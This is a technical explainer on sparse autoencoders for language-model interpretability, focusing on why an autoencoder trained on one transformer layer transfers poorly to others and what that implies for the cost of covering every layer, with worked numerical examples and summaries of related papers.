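# Layer specificity of sparse autoencoders and the cost of interpreting every layer of a transformer

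## The residual stream, sparse autoencoders and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it reads a text and predicts the next word. The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, and a person can often name the kind of text that activates a given direction. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

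Researchers normally fit an SAE to the activations of one layer, and it works poorly on distant layers. Layer specificity is the degree to which an SAE fitted to one layer fails to reconstruct or describe the others. Language models have dozens of layers, so interpreting a whole model with SAEs requires a per-layer suite, which has at least one SAE for every layer.

### A transformer layer as two additions

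Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of fixed length $d$. Every layer then changes that vector by adding to it twice. An attention block adds information that it gathers from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

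$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector after the layer equals the vector before it plus the attention output and the MLP output. The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which rescale vectors. The running total is called the residual stream. At layer 20, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that the attention blocks and MLPs of layers 1 to 20 have added. The output of the twentieth MLP, by contrast, is first computed at layer 20.

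An SAE can therefore take its input from several places in a layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models at three sites per layer: the attention output, read just before the linear map that mixes the attention heads together; the MLP output; and the residual stream after the MLP has added to it. The smaller Gemma 2 models have 26 and 42 layers, so they have 78 and 126 such sites respectively.

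### Superposition and the overcomplete dictionary

Most neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation vector, are hard to interpret on their own. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect interpretable neurons in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out the coordinate axes.

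The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A model that assigns its features (the properties it represents, such as "this passage is French") to such directions can hold far more features than it has dimensions. Features that are active together interfere slightly with one another, so this works well only if few are active at a time (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). If the hypothesis is right, the way to recover the features is to look for an overcomplete dictionary, which is a set of more directions than dimensions. A handful of those directions should be enough to rebuild any one activation.

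Superposition, the theory that motivated SAEs, is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has no more features than neurons, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. The success of SAEs is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### Encoding, decoding and three ways to enforce sparsity

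An SAE has a single hidden layer. It maps an activation $x$ of length $d$ to $M$ hidden values and back:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units is a latent. Its encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, measures how strongly some pattern is present in $x$. When the latent is active, it contributes its decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder directions form the dictionary. The number $M$ is the SAE's width, and $M/d$ is its expansion factor.

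Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while encouraging the SAE to keep few latents active. Without this pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could copy its input without disentangling anything. The activation function $\sigma$ and the penalty together create this pressure, and most papers use one of three combinations of the two.

Early SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, used a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and an L1 penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of all latent activations. Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but that number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the optimiser can't use it. The L1 penalty has a usable gradient, but it biases activations towards zero. Suppose $x$ is exactly $a$ times one decoder direction of length 1, and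 $f$ is the activation of the corresponding latent. The loss is then $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which has its minimum at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is too low by $\lambda/2 $ even though the dictionary contains the perfect direction. This bias is called shrinkage. An SAE could also lower the penalty by making its activations small and its decoder vectors long, so researchers hold every decoder vector at length 1 during training.

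Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK activation keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the sparsity directly and the loss is only reconstruction error. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is.

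*Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token, and the loss penalises that number directly through the term $\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$. Because the count has no useful gradient, training uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate one.

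A toy example shows how TopK and JumpReLU differ from a plain ReLU. Let activations have two coordinates and let the SAE have three latents, for an expansion factor of 1.5. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder directions are the same, and all biases are zero. For the activation $x = (3.1, 3.9)$, the encoder's dot products are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 4.98, and so does JumpReLU with every threshold at 4. The decoder multiplies 4.98 by (0.6, 0.8) and returns (2.988, 3.984), with a squared error of about 0.02. A plain ReLU would keep all three values, and the reconstruction would be (6.09, 7.88), roughly double the true vector. A negative bias of −4 would silence the two weaker latents, but it would also cut the remaining one from 4.98 to 0.98. Training can compensate with larger encoder weights, but a ReLU still ties whether a latent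 is active to the estimate of how active it is, while TopK and JumpReLU separate the two.

### L0, unexplained variance and delta loss

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy case it is 1. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies a separate *Gemma Scope* SAE to the residual stream at each of the 26 layers of a Gemma 2 model. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents for 2,304 dimensions, an expansion factor of about 7. L0 ranges from 59 to 141 across layers, so on average, fewer than 1% of the latents are active on a token. Expansion factors vary considerably. Shu and colleagues cite suites for Llama 3.1 8B with 8 and 32 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions.

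The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the activation the SAE misses. It divides the reconstruction error by the error of a trivial guess that always returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than the constant guess has an FVU of 1. On activations unlike those it was fitted to, an SAE can do worse than the constant guess and have an FVU above 1.

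FVU counts all errors alike, whether or not the model uses the missing information. Delta loss instead measures how much the errors affect the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the language model, replaces the true activation with the SAE's reconstruction partway through, lets the remaining layers finish, and records how much the prediction loss rises. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across their three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream. They conjecture that even a small error in the residual stream damages everything downstream because earlier layers can reach later ones only through it, while a fairly large error in one MLP or attention output does little harm because that output is usually only a small part of the total. A delta loss at one site therefore can't be used to judge what would be a good delta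 loss at another.

The raw number is also hard to interpret. Some researchers report the share of loss that an SAE recovers relative to setting the activation to zero, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, about five-sixths of the way through the network. It scores 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

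All these scores also trade off against sparsity, since an SAE with more active latents reconstructs better. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained several SAEs at each site with different sparsity penalties and compared whole curves of score against sparsity. Even a perfect curve would not show that an SAE explains anything. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything by devoting a latent to each possible vector, and would explain nothing. The field has no agreed measure of dictionary quality.

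### Latents, features and transcoders

Older papers call the hidden units of an SAE "features". *Gemma Scope* and many later papers call these units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the properties the model is supposed to represent. Barez and colleagues use a strict definition of a feature as a structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A latent may or may not meet that definition.

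Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as one would expect for possessives and words like "let's". But the latent misses many apostrophes. Two others respond to apostrophes in different contexts, one in "I'll" and "they'll", the other in "don't" and "wouldn't". One cannot tell from the dictionary alone whether the model has one apostrophe feature, three, or something that fits neither count.

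According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs with the same design and training data but different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, and the frequent and clear latents are the most stable. If two dictionaries for the same layer differ that much, the layers alone cannot explain all of the difference between a dictionary for layer 10 and one for layer 11.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) defines a transcoder as a model with an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE, trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reconstruct its own input. Its latents therefore represent steps in the MLP's computation, unlike an SAE's latents, which represent what a vector contains.

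### The argument from layer specificity

In a passage on training, Shu and colleagues reason that interpreting a language model requires understanding its representations at each layer, that this calls for separate SAEs, and that the cost compounds over dozens or even hundreds of layers. With one tacit assumption made explicit, the argument runs:

1. Dictionaries do not carry over from one layer to another.
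2. Understanding a model needs every layer.
3. The cost of SAEs grows with the number of layers.
4. Sharing SAEs among layers saves only a limited amount.

Conclusion: full coverage of a model is expensive.

Unlike the rest, the claim that understanding needs every layer is about why the expense of full coverage matters. Full coverage could be expensive even if the claim were false, but few people would then have reason to pay for it. Whether it counts as expensive also depends on what it is compared with. McDougall and colleagues call comprehensive suites costly compared with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour.

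*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) notes that the SAE objective uses only one layer's activations and ignores the computations before and after it. Training therefore does not optimize a dictionary to fit any other layer. The dictionary may still work on adjacent layers, because their residual streams differ only by two additions. *Group-SAE* (2024) cites experiments by Ghilardi and colleagues in which SAE weights transferred between layers of one model, both forward and backward. Layer specificity is probably best treated as a matter of degree that depends on the distance between layers.

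Researchers differ on whether they need sparse autoencoders for every layer. Lieberum and colleagues regard a comprehensive suite as essential for circuit analysis, which traces how components in different layers combine to produce a behaviour. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats the choice of layer as a model-selection problem and recommends using held-out data to find the best one, usually in the middle or later part of the network. These positions are compatible because detecting or steering one property is a different task from following a computation from start to finish.

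If each layer gets its own SAE of similar size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. How much sharing SAEs across layers could reduce this has to be measured, because it depends on how far from its training layer an SAE's dictionary stays usable. Shu and colleagues take the existence of methods that train one SAE per group of layers as a sign of how heavy the burden is. But they also report that grouping significantly reduces training time while preserving reconstruction accuracy and interpretability, which is evidence against the premise that sharing reduces the burden little.

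## Why an autoencoder fitted to one layer fails at another

People who call SAEs layer-specific may mean that an SAE trained on one layer reconstructs the activations of other layers badly, that its dictionary lacks features that exist only at other layers, or that its latents do not show which layer computed a feature.

An SAE can reconstruct a feature at other layers without showing which layer wrote it. Suppose that the MLP at layer 2 of a 26-layer model writes a direction meaning "this text is French" into the residual stream, and that no later layer alters it. If an SAE trained at layer 20 has a latent that responds to this direction, the latent will respond just as well at layer 3 or layer 26, so the dictionary already has what it needs to reconstruct the feature there. But even at layer 20, the latent doesn't show that layer 2 wrote the direction. It would respond the same way if layer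 19 had written it, because the residual stream is a running total and the SAE receives only that total.

Reconstruction can also fail when no feature is missing. If a layer applied the same rotation to every activation vector, all the features would survive, but the latents of an SAE trained on the previous layer would point in the wrong directions. Conversely, an SAE trained on layer 11 has no latent for a feature that first appears at layer 12, but if that feature is active on one token in 100,000, it adds so little variance that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at layer 12 barely changes.

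The premise that dictionaries do not carry over between layers concerns reconstruction and missing features. Where a feature first appears is a separate question, related to the premise that understanding a model requires studying every layer. Even with a dictionary that worked perfectly at every layer, a researcher would still have to apply it at each one to find where a latent first becomes active.

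SAEs on MLP outputs narrow down where a feature originates but don't settle it. McDougall and colleagues point out that a feature can be spread over the latents of several layers, and that an MLP may partly pass on its input, for instance as a rotated copy. A latent on the MLP output can then represent something an earlier layer computed. They therefore give some of their transcoders an extra linear connection from input to output, which absorbs the copying so that the latents can represent what the MLP adds.

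### Moving an SAE without changing it

In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi and colleagues (2024) aimed to speed up training by reusing one layer's SAE weights at another layer of the same model. The weights transferred both forward and backward between layers. *Group-SAE*, a later paper co-written by Ghilardi, cites the same experiments as evidence that transfer is limited and that reconstruction gets worse as the SAE moves to more distant layers. The loss of quality correlates with the angle between the layers' activation vectors.

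Features that two layers share often change direction or scale from one to the other. When they do, backward transfer, from a later layer to an earlier one, loses the advantage it might otherwise have over forward transfer. A later layer's dictionary can contain directions for everything that earlier layers wrote, and its latents for features that do not exist yet stay inactive. An earlier layer's dictionary cannot include features that only later layers write.

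Applying an SAE to another layer may also disturb the relations between its latents. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. One is that no latent should be active only when some other latent is active, since otherwise rearranging the two could lower the dictionary's loss. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet the conditions on the dataset they were trained on and increasingly violate them on more distant datasets. Activations from another layer are also unlike the training data, so the same may happen there. A pattern such as "latent A never appears without latent B" might then result from the change of layer and not reflect anything in the language model.

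### A worked example

To separate the causes, suppose a JumpReLU SAE has a latent whose encoder and decoder directions are both the unit vector $d$, and whose threshold is 1. At the layer the SAE was trained on, the feature appears in the residual stream as $2d$. The encoder computes $2d \cdot d = 2$, which is above the threshold, so the latent activates with value 2 and the decoder returns $2d$, an exact reconstruction.

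At a later layer, the same feature appears as $6d'$, where $d'$ is a unit vector at 60 degrees to $d$. The feature is three times as long as before and points elsewhere. The encoder computes $6 \cos 60° = 3$ and the decoder returns $3d$. No other multiple of $d$ would be closer, and still the error is large:

$$\frac{\|6d' - 3d\|^2}{\|6d'\|^2} = \frac{36 + 9 - 18}{36} = 0.75 = \sin^2 60°.$$

Three-quarters of the squared length is missing. At 30 degrees, the missing share would be $\sin^2 30°$, or 25%. The feature's length cancels out of this ratio, so the missing share depends only on the angle.

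Suppose every activation at the later layer also contains a constant shift $4u$, where $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to both $d$ and $d'$. This changes the layer's mean but carries no information, because it is the same on every token. Another latent, for an unrelated feature, has an encoder direction whose cosine with $u$ is 0.3. On every token it receives $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$ from the shift alone, which is above its threshold of 1, so it is always active.

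Two simple repairs are to rescale the activations or to recentre them. Rescaling divides them by 3, which restores the feature's original length, and recentring subtracts $4u$. In both cases, the step is reversed after decoding. The table shows how each repair affects the two latents in the 60-degree case.

| Treatment before encoding | Input to the feature's latent | Share of the feature missing | Input to the unrelated latent |
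|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 75% | 1.2 (active) |
| Rescale | 1 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Recentre | 3 | 75% | 0 |
| Rescale and recentre | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Rescale, recentre and rotate $d'$ onto $d$ | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Rescaling makes things worse here. It shortens the feature, so the latent's input is exactly 1, which is not above the threshold. The latent turns off and the whole feature is lost. Before rescaling, the feature's extra length had kept the latent active despite the rotation. At 30 degrees the input after rescaling would be 1.73 and the latent would stay active, with the same 25% missing as before. Recentring removes the false activation entirely, but only a rotation restores the feature.

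The false activation slightly improves the reconstruction score while making the description of the text worse. The unrelated latent adds 1.2 times its decoder direction to the reconstruction. If that direction equals its encoder direction, the squared error on the shift falls from 16 to 14.56, because the latent points partly along $u$. An experimenter who looked only at the score would not notice that the description had become worse.

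A cosine of 0.3 is high for two unrelated directions. In the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller Gemma 2 model from the previous section, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a shift of length 4 would activate very few latents by chance. A shift of length 48, however, would produce inputs with a standard deviation of 1 across randomly directed latents, and about 16% of those inputs would exceed a threshold of 1. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, roughly 2,600 would be active on every token, compared with perhaps a hundred originally.

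The shift also explains how FVU can rise above 1. FVU compares the SAE's error with the error from always predicting the mean of the layer under test, which already includes the shift. The SAE has only the decoder bias it learned on its original layer, so it must reconstruct the shift from whatever latents point in that direction. If the shift is large relative to the variation between tokens, the SAE's error is larger than that of the constant prediction, even when the SAE reconstructs much of that variation correctly.

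### Norms and thresholds

McDougall and colleagues found that raw activation norms in the Gemma 3 models vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They therefore divided the activations at each site by a fixed number that brings the mean squared norm to 1, chiefly so that the same training settings would work everywhere. After training, they folded this number back into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in raw activations. As a result, each published SAE is tuned to the raw scale of the layer it was trained on, and anyone who moves it to a layer with norms ten times as large has to correct for the difference.

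A JumpReLU SAE is sensitive to the scale of activations because its thresholds stay fixed after training. If all activations become ten times as long, small overlaps that used to stay below a threshold can exceed it, and many more latents become active. If the activations become much shorter, genuine features fall below the threshold and go undetected. Multiplying every threshold by the ratio of the norms activates the same latents as rescaling the activations.

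A TopK SAE has no thresholds, so it avoids most of this problem. If its biases are small, multiplying the activation by a constant leaves the ranking of its latents unchanged. But it keeps $k$ latents at every layer, even where none of them fits, so its L0 looks normal when it is applied to a different layer. A researcher has to detect the failure from the reconstruction error or from latents that are active in the wrong places.

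Rescaling by one number per layer assumes that all features grow together, and some do not. The French feature that layer 2 writes stays the same length because no later layer changes it, even as those layers add other material to the stream. Suppose it has length 2 both at an SAE's home layer and at a later layer where the typical activation is three times as long. The unmodified SAE would reconstruct it perfectly at the later layer. Rescaling shrinks its length to 0.67, below the threshold of 1, so the latent does not fire. No single factor works both for features that grow with the stream and for those that stay the same length, so rescaling can repair the average scale of a layer but cannot be relied on for any particular latent.

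An overall growth in the vector's length makes little difference to the language model's attention blocks and MLPs, because they normalise the vector before using it. An SAE on the raw residual stream does not normalise its input unless someone adds that step.

### Means and outlier directions

Recentring corrects only for a shift that is the same on every token. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream also take on huge values at a few token positions, often the first token of the text. Early MLPs write these values, which are called massive activations. The tokens that carry them serve as attention sinks, on which attention heads can place weight when there is nothing useful to attend to.

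Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect SAEs in ten models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of activation variance. Subtracting the layer's mean does not remove this variance, because massive activations occur on only some tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

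This matters for layer specificity because the direction's share of the variance changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that this share is much smaller at the final layer than in the middle. An SAE trained on a middle layer has latents devoted to a component that is largely gone at the final layer. Conversely, an SAE trained on the final layer and applied to a middle one would have to reconstruct a component that it hardly had to represent in training.

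It also makes FVU treacherous for comparing layers. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction, and call everything else the content. Total FVU is then a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the total FVU is close to $(1-w)$ times the content error. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the content. Suppose someone moves an SAE from one layer to another and its content error is 33% at both. If $w$ is 0.99 at the original layer, the FVU there is about 0.003. If $w$ is 0.3 at the new layer and the SAE still reconstructs the dominant direction well, the FVU there is about 0.23. The FVU has risen seventyfold although the SAE describes the content no worse than before. Conversely, if two middle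 layers share the same outlier direction, an SAE moved between them could have a very low FVU even if it missed most of the second layer's content.

A transfer test should therefore also report the error outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan proposed removing this direction before the SAE encodes the activation and adding it back after decoding, to make SAEs at a single layer more reproducible. This resembles recentring, except that the amount removed varies by token. It is not known whether the method would help an SAE transfer, but it would remove one source of mismatch.

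### Directions that turn

Rescaling and recentring don't change the angle between a latent and its feature, and there is good evidence that this angle changes across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked 17 types of concept through 29 model architectures, giving 493 concept-model pairs. For each pair, it compared the concept's dominant direction at the start and end of the layers in which the model assembles the concept. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of pairs, and the directions were nearly at right angles in 15.4%. By the same calculation as in the worked example, a latent at a cosine of 0.285 to its feature misses 92% of the feature's squared length.

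These figures probably overstate the difficulty for an average pair of layers, because they cover the layers where the model is still forming the concept and its direction should move most. The paper recommends extracting the direction after those layers, once it has settled. If concepts do settle, SAEs from two layers after that point should agree better than SAEs from one layer before the concept forms and one after. Layer specificity would then vary by layer and by concept. An SAE might transfer well for grammatical features that the model finished early and badly for a judgement about tone that it is still forming.

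A feature's direction can also change without any layer rotating it, because layers add to the residual stream. In the worked example, the feature begins as $2d$ and ends as $6d' = 3d + 5.2n$, where $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to $d$ in the plane of $d$ and $d'$. The layers in between have added $1d + 5.2n$ and left the original $2d$ intact. A latent fitted to the later layer will learn $d'$, because $d$ and $n$ now always occur together and using one latent is sparser than using two.

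The changes also show up in measurements that don't use SAEs. The tuned lens, a tool that translates the activations of intermediate layers into predictions of the next word, needs a separately learned map for every layer. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) takes this as implicit evidence that the basis of the residual stream changes with depth. It also reports more direct work by Bhattacharya and Kolli, who split each step from layer to layer into a rigid rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, and a remainder that does not.

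The split is useful because a rigid rotation can be undone. One estimates the best rotation matrix from a sample of activations at both layers, rotates the new layer's activations back, encodes and decodes them with the SAE, and rotates the result forward again. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this kind of correction between training runs, not between layers. It compared five runs of a small transformer that shared their token embeddings but had different random seeds. An SAE trained on one run reconstructed the activations of every other run worse than a constant guess would. A single rotation at each site brought its explained variance to within 0.025 of its score on its own run, which indicates that the runs' dictionaries were nearly equivalent apart from the rotation.

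The comparison is limited because the layers of a single model all add their outputs to the same vector, so one layer's axes can't be rotated independently of the others. In a network trained from scratch, the axes are arbitrary, since the neighbouring weights can undo a rotation of the whole residual stream without changing what the model computes. Changes between layers are therefore less likely to be a single rotation of the whole space, and the part of the change that isn't a rotation is the concern.

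*Polymorphism Is Rotation* also tested the SAE on random Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations but contained no features. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of the noise, far more than it explained on real activations from the other runs. The reconstruction score of these SAEs therefore depended heavily on the input's mean and covariance, and much less on whether the input contained the features that the latents represented. If larger SAEs behave in the same way, a high FVU at a layer the SAE was not trained on is mostly evidence that the layer's statistics differ, and only weak evidence that its features do.

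### Features written and erased on the way

Adjusting the input cannot correct every difference between layers, because an autoencoder has no latent for a feature that was absent from its training data. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) followed two features through the layers of Pythia-160M. The feature for words about visual media was strongest in the early layers and then declined steadily, while the feature for expressions of time grew with depth and peaked late. They relate this to a broader pattern in which features that disambiguate words peak early and features of whole sentences or longer passages build up later.

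Any of three changes could produce the same falling activation curve. A later layer may have erased the feature by writing its negative, the feature's direction may have rotated away from the latent's, or the feature may have kept its length while the rest of the stream grew, so that it shrank only after normalisation. Only erasure removes the feature from the model, but in all three cases an SAE trained on the late layer is unlikely to learn a latent for it, because it contributes little to the variance there.

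Shi and colleagues also counted a little over 3,000 interpretable features, under their criteria, in an SAE three-quarters of the way through Llama 3.2 1B. A design that drew on the layers from one-quarter to three-quarters of the depth gave over 4,000. The additional features included some for units of weight and the Olympics from shallow layers, and some for constructions such as "more X than Y" from deep ones. The exact gain means little, because the counts depend on an activation threshold that the researchers chose and a control that assigned layers at random sometimes found even more features. But the result supports the view that an SAE on one layer misses features that are easy to find on others.

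How much of a later layer is new? Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, approached this by predicting later activations from earlier ones. They fitted a map of the form

$$h_{\text{later}} \approx A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c,$$

where the matrix $A$ can stretch, rotate or otherwise distort the earlier vector linearly and $c$ supplies a shift. The map thus combines rescaling, recentring and rotation, and goes beyond them. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B it explained a large part of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, which they tested with gaps of four, six and eight layers, the part it explained shrank as the gap widened. What is left over is the component that no linear repair of a moved SAE could supply.

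The division into old and new features can make two layers look more alike than their features are. If a later layer always writes a certain feature when an earlier feature is present, the map can predict the new feature from the old one. The new feature then counts as carried over, even though an SAE from the earlier layer would have no separate latent for it. The explained share is also a share of variance, so in models with massive activations a map could score well by predicting little besides the outlier direction.

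### The last layer

The model multiplies the final layer's output by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. No later layer uses this output, so it only needs to determine which token comes next. Information that the model needed for intermediate steps can disappear, leaving room for directions that favour particular tokens.

For this reason, *Group-SAE* leaves the last layer out of its groups and gives it a separate SAE. The paper describes the last layer's activations as belonging to the space of the unembedding, and reports that its pattern of reconstruction errors consistently differed from that of the other layers. Delisle and Tan also found evidence that the last layer differs: in Pythia-1.4B, the outlier direction loses much of its dominance there, where an attention sink has no purpose because no attention blocks remain.

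Rescaling and recentring might correct for differences in mean and scale, but they cannot give a middle-layer SAE the directions for individual next tokens that an SAE trained on the last layer would learn. The step to the last layer can reduce transfer quality as much as many earlier steps combined, so a single curve of transfer quality against distance can mislead if it is fitted to the whole model.

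### Learned maps and a head start in training

If a linear map captures much of the difference between two layers, one could train the map and reuse the first layer's SAE instead of training a new one. The map would take less compute to train because it is smaller. For activations of 2,304 dimensions, a full matrix has about 5.3 million weights, while an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 74 million.

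*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learned linear maps between the residual streams of two models of different sizes and used them to transfer an SAE from one to the other, which is presumably harder than transferring it between layers of one model. When transferred from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, the SAE left up to 42% of the variance unexplained, which is better than chance but clearly worse than an SAE trained on the larger model from the start. A linear map keeps the dictionary recognisable but loses too much for the transferred SAE to replace a native one.

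The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for training. In a pair of Pythia models, an SAE initialized with them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one initialized with random weights, even counting the computation used to learn the map. Ghilardi and colleagues' reuse of weights between layers is based on the same idea. Latents whose features exist at both layers need only small corrections, so more of the training can go toward the new ones. The 30% to 50% figure comes from two models and one level of explained variance, so it's a rough guide at best to how much computation this would save at a neighbouring layer. But it shows that an SAE that is a poor replacement for another can still substantially reduce the computation needed to train it.

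Without further training, an SAE's weights work only at the layer they were fitted to or at layers close to it, but the information in them is useful at more distant layers. This weakens the premise that dictionaries do not carry over, if the premise means that nothing learned at one layer helps at another.

### Why one shared stream does not give one shared dictionary

An autoencoder fitted to one layer fails at another, even though every layer writes to the same residual stream, which seems to imply that one dictionary should work for all of them. A direction that layer 3 writes stays in the stream until something cancels it, and later layers can use it only if they can read it. If layers changed the meaning of directions arbitrarily, the model could not function.

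The residual stream gives layers a common coordinate system, which helps to explain why SAE weights transfer between layers at all. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* cites experiments in which deleting a layer or swapping two adjacent ones left 72% to 95% of a model's predictions intact. That would be surprising if neighbouring layers encoded information in incompatible ways.

Layers can share a coordinate system and still have different features. A dictionary trained on one layer contains the directions that occur at that layer, in the combinations in which they occur there. A direction from layer 3 may persist to layer 20 but appear there only in combination with something layer 12 added, so the SAE for layer 20 learns the sum. Other directions at layer 20 have no counterpart at layer 3. A shared coordinate system does make a single dictionary for the whole stream possible in principle, but that dictionary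 would have to be trained on many layers and be large enough to hold the directions of all of them. There is no reason to expect an SAE trained on one layer to be that dictionary.

The new material at each layer is a small part of the total, but it still seems to matter to the model's predictions. Poduval and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on the full activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, and another set only on the part that the linear map from the previous chosen layer failed to predict. After decoding the second set, they added the predictable part back. The ordinary SAEs explained more of the variance, 82% to 90% against 78% to 86%. But when all four layers were replaced with reconstructions computed from clean activations, the second set preserved the model's predictions better at every level of sparsity. With 320 active latents, its prediction loss was 2.40, against 2.26 for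 the untouched model.

The advantage was less consistent when each replaced layer passed its errors on to the next. The ordinary SAEs then did better with few active latents, while the others did better with 160 and 320. Even so, the experiment suggests that what a layer adds can matter more to the model's output than its share of the variance implies. An SAE from an earlier layer could reconstruct most of a later activation, because the two share so much, and still miss the part that makes the later layer worth studying.

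## Whether a latent at one layer is the same feature at the next

Interpreting a whole model would require a new dictionary for each layer if every layer had its own features, but much of the content of those dictionaries would be duplicated if most features persisted from layer to layer. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have to recognise the same feature in two layers' dictionaries. They can't match latents by number, because latent 500 at layer 10 has no special relation to latent 500 at layer 11.

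### Four tests of sameness

A decoder test compares the two latents' decoder directions. It needs only the SAEs' weights, and a cosine near 1 means that both latents write in nearly the same direction. A firing test runs both SAEs on the same text and measures how strongly the latents' activations correlate. A description test compares the labels a language model wrote for each latent based on the text that activates it most. One causal test removes the earlier latent's contribution from the residual stream and checks whether the later latent turns off. Another amplifies each latent and compares how the model's output changes.

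These tests can disagree. Suppose a latent at layer 10 detects French text, and the feature appears in the residual stream there as $2d$, where $d$ is the latent's unit-length decoder direction. On French text, layer 11 adds $3.46n$, where $n$ is a unit vector at right angles to $d$. The sum is $4d'$, where $d'$ is also a unit vector, and the SAE at layer 11 learns a latent with decoder direction $d'$. Both latents fire on the same tokens, so they pass the firing test. But the cosine between $d$ and $d'$ is 0.5, so they fail the decoder test at any strict cut-off.

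The result of the causal test depends on how layer 11 computed the $3.46n$ it added. If an attention head copied the information from earlier French words, removing $2d$ at this token leaves $3.46n$ in place, and the later latent's input falls only from 4 to 3. The later latent stays active, so the earlier one appears to have little effect on it. If the MLP computed $3.46n$ from $2d$ itself, removing $2d$ removes both, and the later latent turns off.

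Descriptions of latents introduce further errors. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found a pair of latents in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation of 0.99. GPT-3.5 had labelled one as words about padding or cushioning and the other as objects with flat surfaces, although both fire on the words "pad" and "pads". Another pair had almost identical labels, about words of seriousness and urgency, but only 49% of the tokens that activated at least one of the latents activated both.

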